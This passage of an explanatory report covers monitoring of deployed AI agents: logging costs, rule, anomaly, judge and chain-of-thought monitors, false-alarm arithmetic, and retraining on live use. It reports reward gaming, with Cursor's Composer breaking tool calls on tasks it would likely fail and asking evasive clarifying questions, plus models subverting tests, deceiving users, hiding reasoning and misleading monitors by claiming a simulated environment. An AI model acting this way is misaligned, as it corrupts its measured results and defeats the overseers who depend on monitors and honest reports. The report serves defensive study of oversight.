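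Storing the text often costs less than having a model read it. At roughly four characters per token, 10,000 of these runs a day would produce about 17 gigabytes of full prompts or 1.6 gigabytes of additions. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, a model judge would cost $400 a day to read all the additions, or $4,200 to read the full prompts.

In Cisco's survey, 57% of respondents said their telemetry cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. That figure appears to cover all telemetry, not just telemetry from AI, and many respondents were probably estimating, because engineers don't always see both bills. Help Net Security reports that half of the organisations had a surprise telemetry bill this year, and in Elastic's survey 67% had unexpected observability costs. A company may respond by capping its telemetry volume, but an agent stuck in a loop produces a lot of telemetry,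 so the cap could cut off the record just when an investigator needs it.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend setting the amount of monitoring by risk, with more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They argue that engineering budgets usually decide the amount at present. Companies can also run a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small part that looks risky. Anthropic used this method to reduce the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%.

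### The case against recording everything

Even if recording were free, companies would have privacy reasons not to keep everything. Prompts and tool results contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details, and removing the names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help a third party identify the user. Sending the data to an outside observability company also creates another copy, and Bandara and colleagues point out that data-protection law limits how much personal data a company may log there.

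Logs can also contain secrets. If the refund agent includes the payment system's password in a tool call, a trace with full inputs stores it in readable form, possibly where hundreds of engineers can search for it. Anyone who breaks into the trace store can then also access the payment system.

Employees also object to monitoring because a full record of how an office assistant is used shows what each person asked, when, and how often they needed help with the same task. A manager could use that record to rank staff, even though the company collected it to check the assistant. Employees who suspect this may move their questions to personal accounts, and the company would then see less than before.

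Collecting data is of little use if nobody reads it. Rao and colleagues list unused telemetry among the gaps in current practice, and Anthropic's unread transcripts are another example.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is to record less content. The system that Bandara and colleagues propose uses short-lived, read-only credentials to read only metadata about how a company has configured its AI systems, and doesn't access prompts or source code. This metadata can show that a company has switched on a control, such as the removal of personal data from its logs, but not whether a refund was right. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format itself to include privacy rules covering what goes into the log, who can read it and for how long. A company could do this by keeping customers' messages out of the ordinary trace, in a separate store that opens only for an investigation. The agent's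 program should remove passwords before it sends any telemetry, so that they aren't stored in either place.

Unread monitoring data can still be useful, because nobody knows in advance which runs will matter. Anthropic could investigate its incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. That is a good reason to store records cheaply for some months, but storing them doesn't mean that anyone is reading them.

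The objection that monitoring agents also means monitoring employees is the hardest to resolve by technical means, because explaining an agent's action often requires a log of the request that led to it. The company can promise not to use the logs to assess staff, but this only addresses the objection if employees believe the promise.

Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. A rule in the payment system that rejects refunds after day 30 would have stopped every wrong refund without storing any prompts. Companies should use such limits wherever they can state the rule in advance. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that limits are useful but reply that a company can set them only for failures it can predict, and that monitoring is for the others.

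### Which causes better tools could remove

Some poor visibility comes from a shortage of tools, which is how vendors tend to present the problem. But several of the most persistent causes need a decision, a budget or a contract to fix.

| Cause | What better tools could do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Success codes on wrong results | Check results against rules that must hold | Authority to block a result that fails |
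| Delayed errors | Record the age and origin of what the agent read | Little else |
| Scattered logs within the company | Join them under one trace identifier | Authority to impose one format on every team |
| Steps inside a supplier's product | Almost nothing | Access, through a contract |
| No correct answers to compare with | Choose which cases to review | Money for expert reviewers |
| Unclear ownership | Almost nothing | Authority to name an owner |
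| Unregistered agents | Find those that leave traces on company systems | Authority to register them or shut them down |
| Personal accounts | Very little | An approved tool that staff prefer to use |
| Cost of logging | Remove duplicate text | Money for reading the logs |

Tools are also better at preventing a known failure from recurring than at catching a new one. Wu reviewed 15 of his incidents and found that his governance checks had prevented none of them, but that checks added afterwards could block 87% from happening again. Similarly, once an accountant has found the shop's expired policy, an engineer can write an alarm for expired documents in an afternoon. Before that, the shop's best chance of finding the problem is an employee who knows the returns policy, has access to the traces and has time to read some of them every week.

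## How can bad behaviour be detected during a run?

An employee who reads traces once a week would find the expired returns policy only after some customers had been paid. Catching the fault during the run requires a monitor that checks the trace as it is being recorded and raises an alarm while a person or another program can still act.

### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule checks a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. A program compares the fields of the request with conditions written beforehand, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for approval. For the refund tool, the conditions could be that the order belongs to the customer in the chat, the amount is no more than the price paid, and the goods arrived at most 30 days ago. Such a rule takes almost no time to run and always gives the same verdict on the same request. However, it has to use data from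 outside the run. If it took the return period from the policy the agent had retrieved, it would compare the 41 days since delivery with a limit of 60 and approve the payment.

Rules miss whatever their authors did not foresee, including familiar actions in an unfamiliar form. A rule that blocks the command for deleting a folder won't recognise the same deletion in a script that the agent writes to a file and then runs. Anthropic had to deal with this in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that checks actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to the blog gu-log (2026), auto mode judges the contents of a file that the agent writes and then executes, and treats several chained commands as one action. More than 20 default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people.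 A language model applies these rules because conventional code has no exact test for something like "weakening security".

### Statistical anomaly detection

A statistical monitor learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. It can use the number of steps, the order of tool calls, repeated calls or the time each step takes. Many of these monitors need only examples of successful runs, which suits companies that have few labelled failures.

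*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses the classic CUSUM (cumulative sum) method. The monitor gives each step a surprise score, *x*, which measures how unusual the step is compared with healthy runs. It keeps a running total, *S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*), where *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, and raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. For example, if *k* is 1, the threshold is 4, and five steps score 0.5, 1.2, 2.5, 2.8 and 2.9, the total after each step is 0, 0.2, 1.7, 3.5 and 5.4. The alarm comes at the fifth step, although no single step would have triggered it alone. The system then returns the agent to a saved checkpoint before the agent delivers an answer. This restores the agent's own state, but it cannot undo outside actions such as sending an email.

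Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a more detailed test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They ran agents on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and recorded the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) just before each action. From the successful runs, they calculated each number's mean and standard deviation. They then measured how many standard deviations each number in a step was from its mean, and took the root mean square of these distances as the step's score. Each run received the score of its most unusual step.

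They compared this monitor with simpler ones by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
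| How far the text differs from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Verdict of a model judge | 0.433 |

Counting steps works surprisingly well here, because failing agents often keep trying for longer before they stop. But only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. The agent was weak and mostly failed by stopping early, and a company's agent would probably fail in other ways. The activation monitor dropped to 0.624 on failures in which no tool had reported an error, and activations are available only to companies that run the model themselves. In one comparison, the monitor that compared text fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, which suggests that a text monitor tuned on one group of customers may not work on another.

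Early warning is even harder. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a trace, and then on all of it. On the τ-bench customer-service tasks, no method reached an AUROC of 0.70 at any point. On coding tasks, a monitor that used the dependencies between steps reached 0.742 after a quarter of the trace, but a flexible model that used only run size reached 0.794. In live use, there is also no way to know when a quarter of the run has passed, because its final length is not yet known.

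A predictor can also score well by recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor given only static properties of a coding task, before the agent had done anything, scored 0.841. An operator who stopped runs on such a warning would abandon the hard tasks, including those the agent was about to complete. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which learns warning patterns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, gives an example of two runs that begin identically but end differently, so no monitor could tell them apart until they diverge.

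Anomaly detection can easily catch an agent stuck in a loop, but the wrong refunds are close to the hardest case because each looks like an ordinary refund. If the shop fitted its monitor on runs from after 1 April, the baseline for normal behaviour would include the wrong refunds.

### Model judges

A model judge receives some text and criteria, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. A judge that reads only final answers uses little compute, but it would not flag a message saying that the refund is on its way. Given the whole trace, a judge could detect that the policy in span 5 had expired, provided the trace includes the date.

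The judge can also work during the run. In *AgentForesight* (2026), an auditing model reads the run so far at every step and decides whether the agent may continue. The paper argues that a diagnosis after the run comes too late, because the agent may already have spent money on further calls or done something irreversible.

The judge in Naagarajan and Streif's comparison did so badly because it called 99% of runs failures. Ranking runs by the probability it assigned to its verdict was no better than chance. Success on τ-bench depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. The judge was a fairly small open model with one prompt, so a stronger one might do better. But Naagarajan and Streif also cite a study in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65 on a newer version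 of the benchmark. To know whether the airline has a booking, a judge needs access to the database, or at least to the result of a query.

### How well models find errors in traces

Researchers have tested judges more thoroughly on finding where a run went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 148 traces from two agents, one that answers research questions and one that fixes software bugs. Four people with software debugging experience marked 841 errors and noted each one's span and category, such as an invented fact or the wrong choice of tool. The judge receives an entire trace in one prompt and must list the errors with their spans and categories. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right in 11% of cases.

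In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. They compared the usual single prompt with their own method, in which a model scores each model call and tool call separately, for example on whether it followed instructions, and further checks cover the whole run. Both methods used GPT-5.4 in the comparison below.

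| Measure | Research: one prompt | Research: span by span | Coding: one prompt | Coding: span by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported errors in the right span | 29.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Right span and category | 14.6% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |
| Category score (F1, out of 1) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |

The first two rows exaggerate the gain because they give the share of *reported* errors that match an annotation. A judge that reports three obvious errors and misses twenty would score 100%. The gain is much smaller on F1, which also penalises missed errors but doesn't account for where errors occur.

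The single-prompt judge may also have failed because of how it reported errors. About 29% of all spans in TRAIL contain an error (575 of 1,987), so picking spans at random would do roughly as well as GPT-5.4 did on the research traces and much better than it did on the coding traces. It probably recognised some errors but gave the wrong span identifiers, which are long strings of letters and digits. A judge that sees one span at a time can't make that mistake.

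Splitting the trace also reduces coverage. In one example, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and eventually invented them. Checks on single spans caught the invented figures and a badly formed tool call, but missed the poor search and the repeated useless calls. Checks on the whole run caught the invented figures, the poor search and the repeated calls, but missed the badly formed one.

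Another benchmark, Who&When, tests whether a model can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers. The researchers then tried three methods: showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent but only 14.2% for identifying the step.

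Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these accuracies for the step:

| Model | Short traces (9 steps on average) | Long traces (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
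| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short traces and 28 long ones. If those were the sizes, the best and worst models on the long traces differ by only four traces. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, and Claude Opus 5 on 126 of the short traces. The models found the decisive step in 45 to 50% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing. A reviewer who opened only the step that one of these models named would look in the wrong place about half the time.

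It is unclear how high a perfect judge could score, because many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In the rest, the agent simply stopped, and the label marks that point. A rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time on the parts of their benchmark where such failures dominate. Accuracy at locating errors therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a rule like this.

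Buyers should also ask whether the errors in a vendor's test were planted or arose naturally. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by how likely each is to be the decisive error. It found 90.9% of errors that researchers had planted but only 27.1% of those that arose naturally in another dataset. Planted errors are probably easier to spot, but that doesn't account for the whole gap, because the traces with natural errors were also more than four times as long and the program had far fewer of them to learn from.

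Some methods locate failures more accurately than a plain prompt. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx, which derives constraints from the definitions of an agent's tools, was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than prompting at locating failures. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models and found that it often identified the faulty step when the model's own answer did not. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on short traces was 14.3% with the best prompt and 47.6% with the classifier.

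Live monitoring is harder than either benchmark. In both benchmarks, the judge can read the whole run, and in Who&When it is also told that the run failed.

### Monitors that read the chain of thought

When a model reasons in text before it acts, another model can read that text for signs of bad intent, such as a plan to alter a failing test instead of fixing the code. The plan appears before the tool call that carries it out, so in principle the monitor can stop the call. OpenAI used this method to catch models subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems, according to *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Its paper *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, so the monitor need not cost as much as the agent. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI says that reading the reasoning can be far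 more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, assigns a category and severity, and alerts a team. Over five months it covered tens of millions of runs and raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, or at most one per 10,000 runs. A team can manage that many alerts, but the count doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says that with less delay, the same checks could eventually run before an agent acts.

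Reading the reasoning doesn't help when the model is honestly mistaken. In the refund run, the model would write before the payment that 41 days is within 60, which is true and reveals no bad intent. What the model writes can also mislead a monitor, as when Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated. And a model may leave its real reasons out of the text, which becomes more likely if developers penalise it for what it writes there.

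How much the reasoning reveals also varies between models. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A company that upgrades its agent's model therefore has to test its chain-of-thought monitor again, even if neither the monitor nor the task has changed. Some companies cannot monitor the chain of thought because their supplier provides only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

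### Human review

People can approve actions one by one or review a sample of runs afterwards. Approval is less safe than it looks because people soon stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Hyrax, which reports Anthropic's data, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In real use, people approve 97% of requests to run commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they seem to read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

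Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. Users who choose auto mode may also give the agent different work, so this is weaker evidence than the test with dangerous commands. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

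Sampled review is better for measuring how often things go wrong. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its runs are bad. If 1% were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of this size would probably miss a rarer failure, but the reviewer may notice a kind of error that nobody has written a rule or prompt to detect.

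### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs a day, of which 0.1% are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. These figures are invented, and the monitor is better than most of those described above. It flags 90 of the 100 bad runs, missing ten, and 999 of the 99,900 good runs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 91 hours a day, the work of more than eleven people.

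Bad runs are rare, so most of a monitor's alerts would be false even if the monitor were somewhat better. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if their detector were set to flag 10% of good runs, 25% of its alerts would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. They conclude that the detector should rank runs for human reviewers rather than replace them.

A second check on the flagged runs helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of the remaining alerts are real, and reviewing them takes about 11 hours. However, the second check also dismisses nine bad runs that the first one caught.

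| Monitoring | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| With an independent second check | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| With a second check that repeats 60% of the false alarms | 81 | 599 | 12% |

Here, the second check counts as independent if it is no more likely to be wrong about a good run that the first monitor flagged than about any other good run. Two prompts to the same model, given the same trace, are unlikely to be independent in this sense. If the model flags an unusual but legitimate refund under one prompt, it will probably flag it under the other. In the table's last row, the second check wrongly confirms 60% of the false alarms, leaving reviewers with 680 alerts instead of 131.

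Bad runs can also go undetected when monitors make the same errors. If the company sends every run to two monitors that each miss 10% of bad runs, and responds when either raises an alarm, together they will miss about one bad run in 100 if their errors are independent, but ten in 100 if they miss the same runs. When the trace doesn't contain the policy's end date, every monitor that reads only the trace will miss the wrong refund. Checking against other evidence, such as delivery dates in the order system, makes monitors' errors more independent than adding another judge does.

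Anthropic's auto mode shows that a second stage can greatly reduce false alarms in practice. A fast filter, set to block too much rather than too little, passes suspicious actions to a slower check that reasons about them. According to gu-log, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the pipeline missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

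The number of alerts is by itself a poor measure of how well a monitor works. Techzine reports that the monitoring company Codenotary flags about 7% of more than three million agent interactions a day, or about 210,000. Codenotary presents this as evidence of widespread risk, but the article doesn't say how many of the alerts were correct. Spending five minutes on each alert would take 17,500 hours a day. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

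### Checking before an action or after it

A check before an action can prevent harm, but the action has to wait for it. A judge that takes half a second per step would add ten seconds to a 20-step run. A check afterwards doesn't delay the user, however long it takes. It can also use better evidence, since the whole run is available and often the result in the outside system is too.

The amount of computation that monitoring requires depends mainly on how much traffic needs an intensive check. Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its safety filters to about 1% by running the intensive check only on traffic that looks risky. Those filters screen for violations of Anthropic's usage rules. Checking whether a refund was correct could take more computation, because there would be fewer obvious signs for a light first check to detect. Checks after a run can also be limited to a sample, but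 a check meant to prevent harm has to cover every action that could cause it.

A false alarm after a run wastes a reviewer's time, but one that blocks an action does more damage because it stops legitimate work. The chance of a wrongful block grows with the number of calls in a run. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, independently of one another, a run of 20 calls has an 8% chance of at least one wrongful block. If the monitor wrongly blocks 8.5% of calls, that chance rises to 83%, and long runs would almost always be interrupted.

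Whether a company needs to check beforehand depends largely on whether it can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or hands the case to a person. The report gives three criteria for how much of this an agent needs:

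- Stakes, or how serious a failure could be. They are high for an agent that handles sensitive data or works in health care, and low for one that schedules meetings.
- Reversibility, or how easily someone can correct a failure. The report counts payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible.
- Affordances, or what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed workflow.

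The refund agent has a fixed set of tools and each refund is small, but the agent handles payment data and moves money. On these criteria, the shop should check each refund call before it takes effect, and can review order lookups and policy searches later. Partnership on AI recommends layered checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures.

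Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues more strongly for intervening, on the grounds that observability tools only collect traces for people to inspect afterwards. Once an agent is in a state it can't recover from, people can use a log to explain the failure but not to repair it. Cruz therefore proposes a separate layer of software that monitors the agent during the run, takes its whole history into account, and intervenes, for example by correcting the agent's memory, triggering a recovery or enforcing a rule. One of his examples is a system that compresses and reweights the agent's context as it works, so that important text is less likely to get lost.

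This is right about a trace that waits in a database, but the same spans can also feed a live monitor if the harness sends them as each step ends. More importantly, a company can reliably block only what it can reliably detect. With the monitor from the calculation above, automatic blocking would stop 90 bad runs and 999 good ones a day, so it is worthwhile only if a bad run does, on average, more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful block. With the independent second check, it would stop 81 bad runs and 50 good ones, and would be worthwhile if a bad run did more than about 62% as much harm as a wrongful block.

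An exact rule avoids this problem because it produces hardly any false alarms. The shop can safely block a day-41 refund that lacks a manager's approval, but it shouldn't refuse one only because a judge flags the conversation as odd. In uncertain cases, it can lower *C* by holding the payment for a person to review instead of rejecting it. Naagarajan and Streif add that a company could also misuse a cheap monitor to quietly drop failing runs, so the audit trail should include the alerts and what happened to them.

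The shop can sometimes avoid choosing between speed and accuracy by delaying the action. If it pays the day's refunds in one batch at night, a slow judge has hours to read each full trace and compare it with the order system before any money leaves the account.

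## What changes when a system is trained on records of its own use?

A monitored system usually changes only when its developers change it. Some companies also use the evidence that monitoring collects to change the system.

### How the loop works

The loop has five steps:

1. The company deploys a version of the system.
2. It records how people use that version.
3. It turns the records into a reward, which scores behaviour, or into data, such as examples to imitate.
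4. It updates the system with them.
5. It deploys the new version, whose behaviour affects the next set of records.

The last step distinguishes this from ordinary training, in which a model can't alter the data it learns from, such as a fixed set of loan files. A support agent that learns from customer chats influences what customers write next, and if it drives some of them away, it stops getting chats from them to learn from.

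An update can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or only the text the model reads, such as its prompt, long-term memory or retrieved documents. Most of the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* used models whose weights the teams had not tuned, so a company can update a system using records of its own use without training a model.

Suppose the online shop gives its refund agent the previous week's five-star chats as examples to follow. Each week 100 customers ask to return something too late. In the first week the agent wrongly pays 10 of them and correctly refuses 90. If 80% of the customers who get a refund and 20% of those who are refused give five stars, the examples will contain 8 wrong refunds and 18 correct refusals, so 31% will be wrong refunds. If the agent then grants late refunds at the same rate as its examples, it will wrongly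 pay 31 customers in the second week, 64 in the third and 88 in the fourth. A real agent would not copy its examples so exactly, but the ratings would push it towards paying more wrong refunds.

Nobody has retrained the model, so the model version in the trace stays the same. A company can undo a change to the weights by redeploying an earlier version, if it kept one. To undo the refund loop, however, the shop has to find the bad examples and anything the agent saved after reading them.

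### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is the coding agent in Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind Cursor trains Composer on live use with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

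Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the developer's next edit. Cursor says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives the company many accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from. ZenML reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If both are relative changes on the same traffic, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Cursor wanted this result because unwanted suggestions distract people. But a system can also raise its success rate by avoiding work it should have done, as Composer later did in two ways.

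Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. The person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, adds that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and behave differently in it. Training on real use avoids both problems.

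Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from people's use of the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, calculates how to adjust the weights, and tests the new version for serious regressions. If the results are good, it deploys the new version. The process takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is training. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

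At that pace, Cursor could deploy 33 versions in a week. A fault that went unnoticed for nine days, as the intrusion at Hugging Face did, could persist through 43 versions.

Live training does not replace simulation. In a simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times and the trainer can compare the attempts, whereas with a live user it gets only one attempt. A bad attempt also does more harm in live use, where it can spoil somebody's work. People won't use a poor model, so Cassano says real-time RL can only improve a model that is already good.

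For Composer 1.5, Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the first two measures were part of the reward, and Cassano declined to describe the reward signal to Sequoia. If the first measure is calculated as a share of Composer's edits, an agent could raise it by making only safe edits.

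### Broken tool calls that escaped punishment

Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Its model, Composer, began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but training can produce the behaviour without any planning by the model. Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, the average reward for a valid attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Broken calls can become more likely instead, because they are discarded from training, which has the same effect as a reward of zero. On a task with a 90% chance of success, a valid attempt averages +0.8 and remains the better option. The model therefore learns to break its calls mainly on tasks where it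 would probably have failed.

The measured success rate then rises as the real one falls. In a hypothetical example, an agent is given 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 90% of the 700 easy ones and 20% of the 300 hard ones. It completes 630 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, or 69% overall. If the agent makes broken calls on every hard task, those tasks drop out of the data, and measured success rises to 90% (630 of 700) while real success falls to 63% (630 of 1,000).

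| Hard tasks with a broken call | Examples discarded | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Half | 150 | 78% | 66% |
| All | 300 | 90% | 63% |

Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the hypothetical example, a broken call would then earn −1, worse than the −0.6 for an honest attempt.

The same thing can happen with any rule for dropping records if the system's behaviour affects which records the rule drops. A company might leave out runs that time out, or chats in which the customer gave no rating. An agent could then improve its score by running out of time on hard cases, or by ending difficult chats in a way that discourages customers from rating them.

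### Clarifying questions in place of risky edits

Cursor also describes a second, subtler fault. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky.

With the rewards from the previous example, an edit with probability *p* of being good earns 2*p* − 1 on average, and a question earns nothing. Asking is therefore better whenever *p* is below 50%, however clear the request was. A company could penalise each question. A penalty of 0.4, for example, would make asking better only when *p* is below 30%. However, the penalty would apply equally to necessary and evasive questions, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

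Cursor attributes the fault to a quirk in its reward function, which meant that the model's incentive to ask clarifying questions never reversed. Without a correction, the model would have edited much less often. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't explain how. Users may be slow to report a fault like this because a single clarifying question seems careful, and the pattern is visible only across many sessions.

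### Whether repeated retraining settles down

Engineers might hope that repeated training will correct a system's faults until little is left to change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process settles. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

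Their framework uses *θ* for the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. A loss function measures the model's error on each data point. The main definitions are:

- Performative risk is the model's average loss on *D*(*θ*), the data that its own use brings about.
- Repeated risk minimisation is retraining in rounds. Each new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model brought about.
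- A performatively stable model already has the lowest loss on its own data, so retraining returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models.

Stable and optimal models can differ, as a version of the paper's coin-flipping example shows. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction adds a tenth of a point to the default rate. The bank first predicts 50% and observes 70%. It retrains, predicts 70% and observes 72%. It then predicts 72% and observes 72.2%, and its predictions soon settle at about 72.2%. The prediction is now accurate, but the increase from 50% has raised the default rate by about 2.2 points.

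A bank that cared only about average squared error, the usual measure, would exaggerate the risk, because predicting 75% would give it a slightly lower error. The default rate would then be 72.5%, so the prediction would be 2.5 points too high. But the extra defaults would make the outcome less uncertain, which would reduce the average error by more than the inaccuracy would add.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. The three quantities are:

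- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
- *γ*, the strong convexity of the loss, is the least steeply that the loss curves upwards around its minimum.
- *β*, the joint smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its original value. Retraining settles when people react weakly to changes in the model and the loss function has one well-defined minimum.

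If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Suppose a forecast of a clear road attracts enough drivers to jam it, and a forecast of a jam keeps enough drivers away to leave it clear. A model that learns each day from the previous day's traffic will alternate between the two forecasts and always be wrong.

Later work relaxes these conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability however the data respond, but for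 a mixture of several models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that plain repeated retraining still has no guarantee if any of the original assumptions fails.

The original theorem doesn't guarantee that Composer's training will settle, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its weights. The training may still settle, but it could settle on a bad system. Under the old rule, a version that broke its calls on every hard task would have no hard examples left to learn from, so further training might well leave it unchanged.

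### Changing the users instead of the predictions

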